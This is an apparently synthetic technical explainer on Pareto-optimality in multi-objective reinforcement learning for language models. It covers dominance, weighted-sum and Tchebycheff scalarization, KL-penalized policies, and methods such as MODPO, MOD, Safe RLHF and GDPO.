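# Pareto-optimality in multi-objective reinforcement learning for language models, and how to check it

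## What it means for a language model to be Pareto-optimal

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and feedback from several numerical rewards instead of one. Developers of large language models use it because they want several qualities from the same model, most often helpfulness and harmlessness, and improving one can worsen another. When no model scores highest on every reward, the usual standard is Pareto-optimality, a concept from economics named after Vilfredo Pareto. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other available model does better on one reward without doing worse on another. A developer who has trained one model at one chosen trade-off needs to know what evidence would show whether it is Pareto-optimal.

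### Training from human feedback

Most of these rewards stand in for human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a network that scores responses in place of a human judge. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses. This is now one of several stages in a model's later training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

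In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a policy, which is a rule $\pi$ that gives the probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ of each response $y$ to each prompt $x$. The model normally draws its words at random from the probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can get different responses.

The reward model learns from pairs of responses. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, use the standard loss,

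$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)\right],$$

where $y^{+}$ is the response that a person preferred, $y^{-}$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into a probability. Minimising the loss pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Only the difference between the scores enters, so the scores have no natural zero, and in practice different reward models run on different numerical scales, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *VC-Soup*.

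A reward model is an imperfect stand-in, and a policy that maximises its score alone may end up exploiting its errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for a second ingredient, a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

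KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

Helpfulness and harmlessness have been treated as separate objectives since at least *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which collected separate human preferences for each and observed that the two often conflict. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) measured this conflict by taking responses from a model optimised for neither quality and checking how often a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model ranked two of them in the same order. On dialogue prompts, the reward models agreed about 26% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For text summaries, scored for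 quality and for faithfulness to the source, agreement was close to 44%, so the trade-off is much smaller.

One could avoid the issue by training a single reward model on both kinds of preference. Tanwar and Atanasova tried this with 54 small reward models. Of the test cases that a helpfulness-only or a harmlessness-only model judged correctly, the mixed model got 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because an error by the mixed model counts whenever either specialist got the case right, even by luck. But the mixed models often had lower plain accuracy than the specialists too, which is a reason to keep the rewards separate.

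### Objectives, dominance and the frontier

With $m$ rewards $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and a distribution $D$ of prompts, each reward gives one objective, its expected value over prompts and over the policy's responses:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_i(x,y)\right].$$

The list $J(\pi) = (J_1(\pi), \dots, J_m(\pi))$ is the objective vector of the policy $\pi$. The policy class $\Pi$ is the set of policies that count as available alternatives, such as all possible policies or all fine-tunings of one base model. The achievable set is the set of objective vectors that policies in $\Pi$ attain. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) notes that, in general, no single language model policy maximises every reward at once. The definitions therefore have to compare vectors.

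A policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$ if

$$J_i(\pi') \ge J_i(\pi) \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad J_k(\pi') > J_k(\pi) \text{ for at least one } k.$$

Replacing $\pi$ by a policy that dominates it is a Pareto improvement. A policy is Pareto-optimal in $\Pi$ if no member of $\Pi$ dominates it. The Pareto frontier is the set of objective vectors of all Pareto-optimal policies, as defined in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026), though other authors use the term for the policies themselves. The frontier often contains infinitely many points, especially when policies may randomise, according to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021).

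Proofs often use a weaker property. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no policy in the class is strictly better on every objective. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show the difference with an example of five actions and two rewards. One action earns (0.8, 0.7) and another (0.8, 0.2), and no action earns more than 0.8 on the first reward. The action with (0.8, 0.2) is weakly Pareto-optimal because no action beats it on both rewards. It is still a bad choice, and not Pareto-optimal, because the action with (0.8, 0.7) earns 0.5 more on the second reward and the same on the first. A model trained only on helpfulness can end up in the same position, as helpful as any model could be but more harmful than it needs to be.

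Exact optimality is too much to ask of a trained network, so a tolerance helps. A policy is Pareto-optimal within $\varepsilon$ if no policy in the class beats it by more than $\varepsilon$ on every objective. The smallest $\varepsilon$ for which this holds is the Pareto suboptimality gap,

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \sup_{\pi' \in \Pi}\; \min_{i}\; \big(J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi)\big).$$

Qiu and colleagues prove that the gap is zero exactly when the policy is weakly Pareto-optimal, so the action with (0.8, 0.2) also has a gap of zero. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a different tolerance for a whole set of policies, which requires that for every policy in the class, some member of the set comes within $\varepsilon$ of it on each objective. A set can meet this requirement and still contain poor members, so meeting it guarantees nothing about a single model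 chosen from the set.

Dominance compares policies on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so the two reward models can have different scales. Doubling every score from one reward model, for example, does not change which policies are Pareto-optimal. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ does depend on scale, because an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 may be trivial for one reward model and large for another.

### Three responses and a coin

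Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4). A might be a full answer to a risky question, B a refusal, and C a vague answer that reveals a little of the risky information.

If policies may not randomise, there are only three: always A, always B and always C. None dominates another, so always answering C is Pareto-optimal. If policies may randomise, one can choose between A and B with a fair coin. Its expected scores are (0.5, 0.5), which are higher than C's on both objectives. A biased coin also gives a policy that dominates C, as long as A and B each come up at least 40% of the time. C's scores are the same as before, but always answering C is no longer Pareto-optimal because the larger class of policies includes some that dominate it.

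The survey gives a similar example, adapted from work by White in 1982, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that randomising policies reach outcomes that deterministic ones cannot. Language models normally randomise, but a model set to choose its most probable next word every time follows a deterministic policy. Flipping a coin to send each prompt to one of two separate networks achieves the average of their scores, but a single network of the same size may not be able to imitate this mixture. Lee and colleagues therefore call it an idealisation to assume that the policies of one parameterisation are closed under mixing.

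The coin flip may not be better than C, even though it dominates C in expected scores. The survey points out that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the usual frontier is based on expected returns. A user who judges each response by the worse of its two scores would prefer C, because C gives them 0.4 every time and the coin flip gives them 0 every time.

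The list of objectives matters as much as the class of policies. If we add a third reward that only C earns, C is Pareto-optimal again. Papers also differ on whether the KL penalty belongs to the objectives. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, subtract it within each objective. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) subtracts a penalty of this kind once, from the weighted sum of the rewards. Lee and colleagues use the raw rewards as objectives and treat the shortfall caused by the penalty as a source of error. This choice can determine whether a policy is Pareto-optimal. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability, $\beta = 1$, and the two rewards have equal weight. The best policy under the penalty answers C about 31% of the time and scores roughly (0.47, 0.47). That policy is Pareto-optimal if each objective includes the penalty, but the coin flip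 dominates it if the objectives are the raw rewards.

Changing the scorer can also change the frontier. Tan and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with two models trained on a single reward each, scoring all three first with reward models and then with another language model as judge. Their model dominates only one of the two by the judge's average scores, and only the other by the reward models' averages.

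Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal also depends on the distribution of prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally frequent, and the possible responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the first and (1, 0) and (0, 0.2) on the second. A policy that picks (1, 0) on the first prompt and (0, 0.2) on the second is Pareto-optimal on each prompt taken alone. But its average is (0.5, 0.1), while the opposite choices average (0.5, 0.5). The policy gives up a point on the first objective to gain 0.2 in harmlessness on the second prompt, when the same sacrifice on the first prompt would gain 1. If the first prompt were removed from the distribution, the same policy would be Pareto-optimal. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines optimality for a single sample given a single prompt, which is different from optimality of a policy on average.

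Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that optimality from one starting state and optimality on average over starting states coincide, but only for processes that keep returning to every state. Prompts do not meet this condition, because answering one prompt never leads the model to another. A claim that a model is Pareto-optimal can therefore be checked only if it specifies a policy class, a list of objectives and a distribution of prompts.

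### Refuting is easier than confirming

One dominating policy was enough to show that always answering C is not optimal, but showing that the coin flip is optimal requires ruling out all of the infinitely many policies in the class. The two scores add up to 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.8 for C, so the two objectives of any policy, however it randomises, add up to at most 1. A policy that dominated (0.5, 0.5) would need a sum above 1, so no such policy exists.

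The argument in the example takes three additions, but for a real language model nobody can list the alternatives, let alone score them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a single prompt has $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Qiu and colleagues prove that for every policy that is not Pareto-optimal, some Pareto-optimal policy dominates it. This narrows the task a little, because it would be enough to compare a policy with the frontier. But the frontier is unknown, and *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) reports that the full set of Pareto-optimal policies is usually very difficult to obtain in practice.

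It is easier to show that a model is not Pareto-optimal than to show that it is, as the experiments of Tan and colleagues illustrate. A language-model judge gave their model average scores of 5.71 for helpfulness and 9.28 for harmlessness, compared with 5.18 and 8.87 for a model trained with a rival method that balances the gradients of the objectives. If those averages are accurate and both models belong to the class in question, they are enough to show that the rival model is not Pareto-optimal on the judge's scores. They don't show whether Tan and colleagues' own model is Pareto-optimal. A long and competent search that fails to find a better model is some evidence of optimality, but its strength depends on how good the search was at finding better models when they existed.

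### Three claims that papers run together

| Claim about a model | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Undominated among candidates | A better model among those actually compared |
| Pareto-stationary | A small change of the parameters that improves every objective to first order |
| Pareto-optimal | A better model anywhere in the policy class |

A Pareto-optimal model is undominated in any set of candidates drawn from its class. If the objectives vary smoothly with freely adjustable parameters, it is also Pareto-stationary. A model can be undominated in a particular set of candidates, or Pareto-stationary, without being Pareto-optimal. In the example, A, B and C are all undominated when compared only with one another.

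In *VC-Soup*, Xu and colleagues correctly define a Pareto-optimal model by comparison with every other model, but their method compares only a sample of merged models. It trains one model per human value, merges the parameters in various proportions, scores the merged models on a small validation set and discards the dominated ones. The paper calls the remaining models the Pareto frontier, although the procedure shows only that no other merged candidate dominated them on that validation set. A model trained another way, or merged in proportions that weren't tested, could still dominate any of them.

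It is harder to notice when a paper mistakes stationarity for Pareto-optimality, because the paper usually includes a theorem. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that their training method converges to Pareto-critical points, another name for stationary points, and report better "Pareto trade-offs" than earlier methods. The theorem covers only small parameter changes, and the experiments compare only a few methods, so both can be right even if a better model exists further away. Tan and colleagues start from this possibility, arguing that training can settle at a local optimum where one objective must get worse before the model can reach a better policy. However, their own theorem proves convergence only to a subset of the stationary points, which they also define using gradients, so it does not establish Pareto-optimality either.

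### Four views of the evidence

Researchers hold four different views on what it takes to get from the weaker claims to the strong one. The oldest is that training on a weighted sum of the rewards is enough, since a policy that truly maximises a sum with positive weights cannot be dominated. The second is that training should stop when the gradients show that no objective can improve without making another worse. The third is that researchers should train models on many trade-offs, compare them and keep the undominated ones. The fourth and most demanding is that optimality must be proved by bounding how much any alternative in the class could gain.

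## The view that training on a weighted sum of rewards is enough

A developer with several reward models can multiply each reward by a fixed weight, add up the results and train on the total. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this method, linear scalarization, as by far the most popular way to combine objectives in multi-objective decision problems. Most work on language models with several rewards uses it too, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues noted in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023).

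The case for the method rests on two theorems. The first is that a policy that maximises a weighted sum of rewards with positive weights is always Pareto-optimal. The second is that, if policies may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some such sum, so using weighted sums doesn't rule out any Pareto-optimal policy.

### Positive weights guarantee optimality

Let the weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ be positive and add up to 1, and write $J_w(\pi) = \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$. Suppose that $\pi$ maximises $J_w$ over the policy class, and that some policy $\pi'$ in the class dominates $\pi$ all the same. Then every difference $J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi)$ is at least zero and one of them is above zero, so

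$$J_w(\pi') - J_w(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \big(J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi)\big) > 0.$$

But $\pi'$ cannot have a higher weighted sum than the maximum. So no policy dominates $\pi$.

The proof assumes nothing about the policy class, so it holds for networks of one fixed size, fine-tunings of one base model and deterministic policies. If a policy's weighted sum is only within $\delta$ of the maximum, its Pareto suboptimality gap is still at most $\delta$, because an alternative's smallest gain cannot exceed the weighted average of its gains.

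Maximizing a weighted sum guarantees Pareto-optimality only if every weight is positive. With all the weight on the first reward, the actions worth (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2) tie, so training could settle on the second even though the first dominates it. If any weight is zero, maximizing the sum guarantees only weak Pareto-optimality.

### Every frontier point has its weights, if policies may randomise

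The converse depends on the shape of the achievable set. If one policy attains the objective vector $u$ and another attains $v$, a policy that follows the first with probability $t$ and the second otherwise attains $tu + (1-t)v$. The achievable set therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. Lu and colleagues proved convexity for decision processes with many steps, where an action also affects what happens later.

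Qiu and colleagues sharpened this result by showing that the achievable set is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, when there are finitely many states and actions. A language model with a finite vocabulary, a maximum response length and a finite list of prompts meets this condition. For the responses A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.4, 0.4), the polytope is the triangle with corners A, B and C, and its frontier is the edge from A to B.

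If the achievable set is convex, a straight line through any point on its frontier, or a plane if there are more than two objectives, separates the set from the points that would dominate that point. The slope of the line gives a set of weights for which the point maximises the weighted sum. If the set has a curved edge, one of those weights may have to be zero. For instance, the rightmost point of a disc is Pareto-optimal but maximises only the sum that ignores the second objective. Qiu and colleagues prove that when randomising policies form a polytope, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that maximise a weighted sum in which every weight is positive.

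Some goals that don't look like a weighted sum also fit this scheme. For example, a developer might want to make the worst objective as good as possible, to be fair to different groups of users. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this problem has the same optimal value as a weighted-sum problem whose weights make the best attainable sum as small as possible. In the three-response example, those weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the best attainable sum is 0.5. The fair coin flip between A and B also scores 0.5 on its worse objective.

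### With a KL penalty, the best policy has a formula

Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the weighted sum, and the best policy for a given set of weights then has a closed form. For a single prompt, write $R(y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$ and define

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $R(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. If we substitute this into the penalised objective, the reference model cancels:

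$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[R(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_w).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi_w$, so $\pi_w is the only maximiser. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the same form for general control problems, with estimates of long-run value in place of rewards.

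The formula does not make $\pi_w$ easy to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Zhou and colleagues avoid the sum in a method called multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). People's preferences on one reward, say helpfulness, depend only on the difference between the scores of two responses, and $Z(x)$ drops out of that difference. Solving the formula for reward $k$ and inserting it into the standard loss for preference data gives

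$$-\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \sum_{j \ne k} w_j\big(r_j(x,y^+) - r_j(x,y^-)\big)\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model in training. The last sum is a margin that brings in the other rewards. If people found $y^+$ more helpful but the harmlessness reward model scores it much lower than $y^-$, the margin is negative, and the model needs to favour $y^+$ less strongly to achieve the same loss.

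MODPO thus replaces reinforcement learning with a classification problem. With unlimited data and exact reward models, the policy that minimises its loss is $\pi_w$. In experiments on safety and on writing long answers to questions, Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, using about a third of the computation. MODPO still requires a separate training run for each set of weights.

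Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the formula to avoid those extra runs. Suppose a developer has trained one model per reward, each with the same reference model and the same $\beta$, so that $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_i/\beta)$. Raising each model's probabilities to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives

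$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\right),$$

which is $\pi_w$ again. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), applies this product one token at a time and always picks the token with the highest value. Users can therefore change the weights without any new training.

MOD approximates $\pi_w$ in two ways. It picks the best token at each step, which may not lead to the best whole response. Also, a method that always picks the top response is deterministic, whereas $\pi_w$ is a distribution. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 40% and A and B 30% each, with $\beta = 0.5$ and equal weights. The product is largest for C, so greedy decoding would answer C every time, even though the coin flip between A and B dominates always answering C.

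Shi and colleagues compared MOD with reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. MOD's scores generally lay above those of the retrained models for summaries, but they lay below for a chat assistant balancing harmlessness and humour. If both methods had found $\pi_w$ exactly and sampled from it, their scores would have matched. The differences may come from greedy decoding or from imperfect training, either of the single-reward models or on the weighted sum.

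### The penalty moves the policy off the reward frontier

The guarantee for $\pi_w$ covers the penalised objective, and this matters when one asks whether $\pi_w$ is Pareto-optimal. Take the three responses again with a reference model that gives each the same probability, this time with $\beta = 0.5$ and both weights at 0.5. The weighted rewards are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C. The formula gives:

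| Response | Weighted reward $R$ | $\exp(R/\beta)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2.718 | 0.355 |
| B = (0, 1) | 0.5 | 2.718 | 0.355 |
| C = (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 2.226 | 0.290 |

The trained policy's expected reward on each objective is therefore $0.355 + 0.4 \times 0.290 = 0.471$. A fair coin flip between A and B has an expected reward of 0.5 on both objectives, so it dominates the trained policy when only reward is counted.

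However, the coin flip is much further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 0.405 against 0.004 for $\pi_w$. The penalty lowers the coin flip's weighted sum to 0.297 and hardly changes that of $\pi_w$, which becomes 0.469. If we count closeness to the reference model as a third objective, $\pi_w$ maximises a sum with positive weights, so it is Pareto-optimal by the first theorem.

Almost any model trained this way also falls short of the frontier, because the formula gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce, including the bad ones. Such a policy can be on the frontier of the raw rewards only if, for some set of positive weights, all the possible responses to each prompt have the same weighted sum of rewards. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the shortfall but doesn't remove it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy still answers C about 16% of the time and scores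 0.484 on each objective. Zhou and colleagues call the set of all $\pi_w$ the Pareto front, which is correct only with the penalty included.

### Thresholds are weights in another form

Some developers find weights hard to choose and prefer to set a minimum standard. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harm, measured by a separate cost model, below a threshold. They first wrote the constraint to require every response to be safe, but changed it to limit average harm because the stricter version was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

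To solve the problem they used a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price on harm that training adjusts as it goes:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big].$$

Here $J_R$ is expected helpfulness and $J_C$ is expected harm minus the permitted amount. $\lambda$ rises when the model is too harmful and falls when it is safer than required. At any fixed $\lambda$, training maximises a weighted sum with weight 1 on helpfulness and $\lambda$ on harmlessness. The developer sets the permitted amount of harm instead of the weight, and training searches for the weight automatically.

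The method in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) has the same structure. It maximises people's preference for the model's responses on a primary quality, minus a KL penalty, and requires minimum levels on the other qualities. Its solution is again the reference model multiplied by an exponential, whose exponent contains the primary preference plus $\lambda$ times the secondary ones. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that constrained training with multipliers is algebraically the same as a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

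Agnihotri and colleagues nevertheless present their method as an improvement on weighted sums, citing two toy problems in which policies trained on weighted preferences missed much of the frontier. In one of them, the rewards for a response $y$ between 0 and 1 are $\sqrt{y} - y$ and $-y^2$, plus terms that depend only on the prompt. Both are concave in $y$, so changing the weights moves the best response smoothly from one end of the frontier to the other, reaching every trade-off. The shape of the frontier therefore cannot explain the failure, and a more likely cause is the training procedure or the use of too few weights.

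When policies cannot randomise, a threshold can select a policy that no weighting selects. Suppose the only policies are always A, always B and always C. A developer who wants the most helpfulness with a harmlessness of at least 0.4 should choose C, but training with a multiplier $\lambda$ will not find it. For every $\lambda$, either A or B has a higher combined score than C, so training would swing between A and B.

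### Frontier points that weights miss

This is the best-known weakness of weighted sums. When the weights add up to 1, at least one of A and B scores 0.5 or more, while C always scores 0.4. So no choice of weights makes C the best, even though it is Pareto-optimal among the three deterministic policies. Qiu and colleagues prove that for deterministic policies the first theorem still holds but the second can fail.

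The second theorem requires a class of models that contains the mixture of any two of its members. Language models usually randomise, but this does not guarantee the condition, because a network of limited size may be unable to reproduce the mixture of two other networks. If the class lacks some mixtures, some of its Pareto-optimal models may maximise no weighted sum. Showing that a model maximises no weighted sum therefore refutes its optimality only when the class is closed under mixing. The first theorem does not require this condition, so a developer who has actually maximised a sum with positive weights still has a Pareto-optimal model, though perhaps not at the trade-off they wanted.

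Ties are another difficulty. With equal weights, always answering A, always answering B and every mixture of the two have the same weighted sum of 0.5. Training could return any of them, from a model that always gives the risky answer to one that always refuses. If the weights change to 0.51 and 0.49, always answering A becomes the only maximiser. Qiu and colleagues count such ties as a failure of control because many trade-offs are optimal under the same weights, so choosing the weights cannot select one of them.

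The KL penalty largely fixes this problem. $\pi_w$ is unique, so there are no ties, and $\pi_w$ changes smoothly with the weights. In the example, A is $e^{(w_1 - w_2)/\beta}$ times as likely as B. At $\beta = 0.5$, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 make A about 1.5 times as likely as B. When $\beta$ is very small, the sudden jump returns.

### Tchebycheff scalarization

A different way of combining objectives handles both missed points and ties. Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) scalarization compares a policy with an ideal point $z$, whose coordinates are slightly above the best value that any policy attains on each objective separately. It then minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

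$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_i\; \lambda_i\,\big(z_i - J_i(\pi)\big).$$

In the example, the ideal point is (1, 1) if we ignore the small addition. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.3 for C and 0.5 for A and B, so the method selects C from the three deterministic policies. If mixing is allowed, the solution answers A with probability $\lambda_1$ and B with probability $\lambda_2$. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give A 70% of the time. With mixing, each trade-off on the frontier has its own weights.

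Qiu and colleagues prove that Tchebycheff scalarization can find every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies randomise. But its guarantee for a single solution is weaker than that of weighted sums. With positive weights, a minimiser is only certain to be weakly Pareto-optimal, unless it is unique. A smoothed version, which replaces the maximum with a differentiable approximation, better separates Pareto-optimal policies from those that are only weakly Pareto-optimal.

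The method is also harder to carry out. Finding the ideal point requires solving a separate problem for each reward, and the maximum makes the objective non-smooth. Computing the largest shortfall for each response and training on it as an ordinary reward solves a different problem. In the example, C has the smallest shortfall of any single response, so a model trained this way would always answer C, although the coin flip dominates that policy in expected scores.

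Qiu and colleagues get around these obstacles with an algorithm that updates the policy, the ideal point and a set of internal weights in turn. It provably works only for randomising policies, for which weighted sums already reach the whole frontier. They leave efficient algorithms for deterministic policies as an open question. In *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a weighted Chebyshev objective for non-convex objectives, but they aim for Pareto-stationary policies, which may not be Pareto-optimal.

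### Benchmarks with concave frontiers

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how much of a frontier each method finds. In their first task, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasure is further away. The known frontier has ten points and is concave, meaning it bends inwards, below the straight line between its ends. Shah and Jeewa trained an agent with 11 sets of weights and repeated the experiment ten times.

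Weighted sums found two of the ten points, the nearest and furthest treasures. Chebyshev scalarization typically found three. Pareto Q-learning found nine. It keeps a set of undominated options at every step instead of combining the rewards.

Theory predicts this result for weighted sums when policies are deterministic, but the result would be different if the submarine could randomise. Weighted sums found two points, with treasure and time scores of (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), and missed others, including (6.78, −7.46). A submarine that went to the furthest treasure in about 85% of episodes and to the nearest in the rest would match the missed point's time on average and collect an average of 15.9 units of treasure, so the missed point is not on the frontier when policies can randomise.

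The Chebyshev formula's result is more surprising, since in theory it can reach all ten points. But the theorem behind this applies to whole policies, and the agent applied the formula at each step to its estimates for each action. In a second task, with three objectives and an unknown frontier, Chebyshev did worse than weighted sums. Its policies dominated a volume of 49 in objective space, compared with 71 for weighted sums.

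Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report similar trouble with smooth Tchebycheff in *GraphAllocBench*, a benchmark in which an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands. They consider the method more robust than weighted sums on non-convex frontiers, but their agent still struggled when the frontier was also broken into separate pieces. For example, some objectives gave no reward until production passed a minimum. The agent often produced too little to earn that reward, wasting resources that could have served another objective.

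These experiments are weak evidence against using weighted sums for language models, because language models randomise and the policies in the experiments do not. They are stronger evidence that the alternatives can fail in training to reach parts of the frontier that they can reach in theory.

### The guarantee needs the true maximum

For a developer who has trained one model, the more serious problem is that the first theorem applies only to a policy that maximises the weighted sum. Choosing positive weights sets the goal of training but gives no evidence that training reached it. If another model has a higher weighted sum, then training fell short, but the developer's model is not necessarily dominated, because the other model might be better on one reward and worse on another.

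The rewards used in training may also differ from the ones the developer has in mind. Preference data do not fully determine a reward, and if a learned reward has a different scale, a weight of 0.5 has a different effect. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives conditions under which a policy that maximises a weighted sum of learned rewards is also Pareto-optimal for the true ones, either exactly or within a tolerance. These results also assume that the policy maximises the sum.

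A widely used training algorithm shows how a run can fall short. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt, adds up the rewards of each response to get $R_j$, and computes an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *GDPO* that dividing by the standard deviation erases some differences between rewards. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one response scores 0 on both rewards and the other scores 1 on one of them, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the other response scores 1 on both, so training favors satisfying two rewards no more strongly than satisfying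 one.

Their alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group, adds the results and rescales the sums across the batch. Before that last step, a response that earns both rewards has an advantage of 1.41, and one that earns a single reward has 0.71. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Over five runs, GDPO typically scored higher than GRPO on both rewards. On competition mathematics, it raised accuracy by up to 6.3 percentage points and kept more responses within the length limit.

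This result counts against the weighted-sum view because positive weights did not prevent a dominated outcome. Both methods trained the same model on the same two rewards, and GRPO's policy ended up worse on both. The erased differences may not fully explain this, however. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation restores the distinction between one reward and two, but when Liu and colleagues tried this, the model failed to learn the format.

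GDPO has its own drawback, because normalising each reward separately changes the effective weights from prompt to prompt. In the earlier example, two equally frequent prompts each have two responses, which score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the first prompt and (1, 0) and (0, 0.2) on the second. A model that chooses at random on both prompts averages (0.5, 0.3). Always choosing (0, 1) on the first and (1, 0) on the second averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates it. On each prompt, the response that scores higher on one reward scores lower on the other. After separate normalisation, each response's two advantages are equal and opposite, so with equal weights they cancel and the model doesn't change. GRPO would compare total rewards, which are 1 and 0.2 on the second prompt, so it would favour the first response there and move the model towards (0.75, 0.25), which is on the frontier.

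The same cancellation affects an example in *GDPO*, in which three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another. Liu and colleagues present it as a case where GDPO preserves a difference that GRPO loses. Each reward produces non-zero advantages, but with equal weights each response's two advantages sum to zero.

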